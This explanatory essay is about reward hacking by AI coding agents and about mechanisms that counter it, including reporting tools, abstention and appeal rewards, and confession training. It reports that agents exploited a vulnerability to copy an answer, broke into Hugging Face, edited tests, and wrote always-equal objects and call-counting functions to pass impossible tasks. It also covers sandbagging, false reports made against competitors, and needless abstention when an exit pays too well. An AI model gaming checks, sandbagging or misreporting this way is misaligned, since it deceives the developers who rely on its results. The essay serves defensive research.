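OpenAI has seen agents game tasks when they lacked a legitimate alternative. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly exploited their environment when the intended tools were missing or broken. One agent that had to recreate a program used a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. In the later evaluation whose agents broke into Hugging Face, 198 tasks, or 22% of the total, had never been solved by any model. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking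 toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that these tasks accounted for 93% of what the agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes and proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

### Exits on impossible coding tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks that models can pass only by hacking. They took problems from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same input. The researchers told models in the prompt to follow the instructions rather than the tests and not to edit the tests, although the models were able to edit them.

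GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which uses shorter, self-contained problems. Besides editing tests, models wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or functions that counted how often a test had called them and changed their output based on the count.

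Zhong and colleagues then let models end a run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a human. This option cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time. Performance on the ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

The original prompt had told models to stop if they found a flawed test. But the software kept returning failed submissions and giving the model more turns, so stopping didn't end the run. The improvement may therefore have come from an exit that worked, although the new instructions also drew attention to it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) criticises the benchmark for never recording these exits separately. Runs where the model flagged the task and runs where it tried honestly and failed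 both count as not passing, so the 9% figure doesn't show how often the model reported the problem in the other runs.

Newer models still cheat on such tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of a set of impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5.

Gomez recorded how often models used a legitimate alternative to gaming the tests. Eight models worked on nine programming problems that had correct solutions but faulty checkers or test data. Some runs included a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some included a written policy against gaming the tests, and some included both. Hacking here means storing answers or editing test files.

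| Provided to the model | Runs with hacking | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | – |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The models solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, so having the tool didn't make them give up. They could report a fault and keep working. All the hacking that remained with both measures came from two Gemini models, one of which hacked more often with the tool alone than with neither measure.

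Models often noticed the faults even without a reporting tool. Across all the runs, they expressed concern in their visible reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in the submitted answer only 12% of the time. The prompt also told models that reporting was always preferable to gaming, so the tool's effect is hard to separate from the effect of that instruction.

### Exits that pay too well

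Neither experiment rewarded models for stopping, so neither gave them a reason to stop needlessly. Training with a reward for stopping would. If a model solves a task with probability $s$, an exit that always gives a reward of $e$ is the better choice whenever $e > s$. At $e = 0.6$, the model would abandon tasks that it can solve only half the time. Even a small reward can have this effect on hard tasks, as it did for the solver that declined almost everything in Agarwal and colleagues' work.

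Just telling a model how to abstain can also make it abstain needlessly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested 12 open models on 500 questions with a stated scoring rule that set how confident a model should be before answering. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that named a reply for abstaining raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that line in place changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Abstention had little room to rise by then, but it didn't rise with the threshold when the line was absent either. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which often abstains does so based on its chances of success.

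A developer can reduce the incentive to file false reports by rewarding a report only when a check confirms that the task is broken. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of reports about sound tasks, a false report earns an average reward of $0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.03$. An honest attempt is then better unless its chance of success is below 3%.

### Appeals with evidence

One design for such a check works like an appeal in court:

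1. The model suspends the task and claims that the task is impossible or ambiguous, or that the verifier is wrong.
2. It attaches evidence that is easy to check, such as the name of a missing file or a correct answer that the verifier rejects. If the instructions are ambiguous, it asks the one question that would settle the matter.
3. It states the probability that the appeal will succeed.
4. A separate judge looks at the task, first without the model's argument and then with it. This makes it easier to notice when a persuasive appeal has changed the verdict. Difficult cases go to a more expensive judge and eventually to a person.
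5. If the appeal succeeds, the model earns the exit reward and the developer repairs or removes the task. If it fails, the model returns to work.

The evidence matters because a missing file is much easier to confirm than a vague complaint. Letting the model appeal the verifier's decisions also protects honest work from false alarms, which make audits and adversarial verifiers less effective.

The stated probability $q$ can be scored with the Brier rule, which deducts $(q - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average deduction is

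$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. A model with a 30% chance loses 0.21 on average if it states 30%, and 0.57 if it states 90%. This makes the rule "proper", meaning that an honest estimate gets the best average score.

But the Brier rule rewards accurate probabilities even when the appeal isn't worthwhile. A model could appeal against a good task, state a 0% chance of success and lose nothing. If accurate estimates earned a bonus, it could collect one for every hopeless appeal. A penalty for failed appeals would discourage this. With an exit reward of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.1, and leaving the Brier deduction aside, an appeal is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 14%.

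Fees and deductions give a model a reason never to appeal, since that avoids both. The developer therefore also needs to check a random sample of the tasks where the model didn't appeal. For each one, the model states how likely an appeal would have been to succeed, the judge examines the task, and the model loses reward if the judge finds a fault that the model had rated as likely. The developer can also plant tasks with known faults, but still needs to check ordinary tasks at random, since a model might learn to recognise the planted ones and appeal only on those.

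Evidence on false reports is limited. In Gomez's experiment, 153 of 154 reports correctly identified the fault, but every problem contained a fault and the models gained nothing by lying. Gomez also cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. In that setting, a judge that relies on the agent's account would be easy to exploit, so the judge needs to reproduce the evidence itself.

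### Confessions with a separate reward

An appeal gives the model an alternative to hacking, while a confession comes afterwards, when the model is asked whether it hacked. Asking can make disclosure much more likely. In Ghosh's experiments, models that were asked for a final report disclosed the hack in all 55 runs that had one. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 runs with a hack.

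OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to admit when it has broken instructions. After the model answers, a system message requests a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty. The report and the answer are each trained only on their own score, so a model that admits to a hack keeps the reward for the hack and earns another for admitting it.

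The method needs separate rewards for the task and the confession. If confessing a hack reduced the task reward, training would push the model to deny it. If the confession reward also reinforced the answer, the model might learn to produce hacks that are easy to confess. Suppose a hack and a correct solution each earn 1 for the task, but the judge gives 0.9 to a report that admits editing a test and 0.8 to a report that the solution is sound. Training on the total would favour the hack. Separate rewards remove this direct incentive, although both still change the same model.

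*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why an honest confession might earn more reward than a lie even when the judge is fallible. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling its tests, so hacking the tests earns more than trying to solve the task. If the confession judge is just as easy to fool, a false denial also succeeds half the time. But the model can show the judge how it hacked the tests, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

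They tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to write the required word count in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

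Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model followed instructions in the total. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, and describes the work as a proof of concept with limited computation and data.

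Training with a newer version of the method made the model more likely to state that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In most of the failures on this test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a score that would block its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer the report's questions honestly without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

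A hack earns the same reward whether or not the model confesses to it. The developer can use the confession to repair the test or train a monitor, which makes the same hack earn less reward later. Deducting reward from the confessed answer would be quicker, but it would again give the model an incentive to deny the hack.
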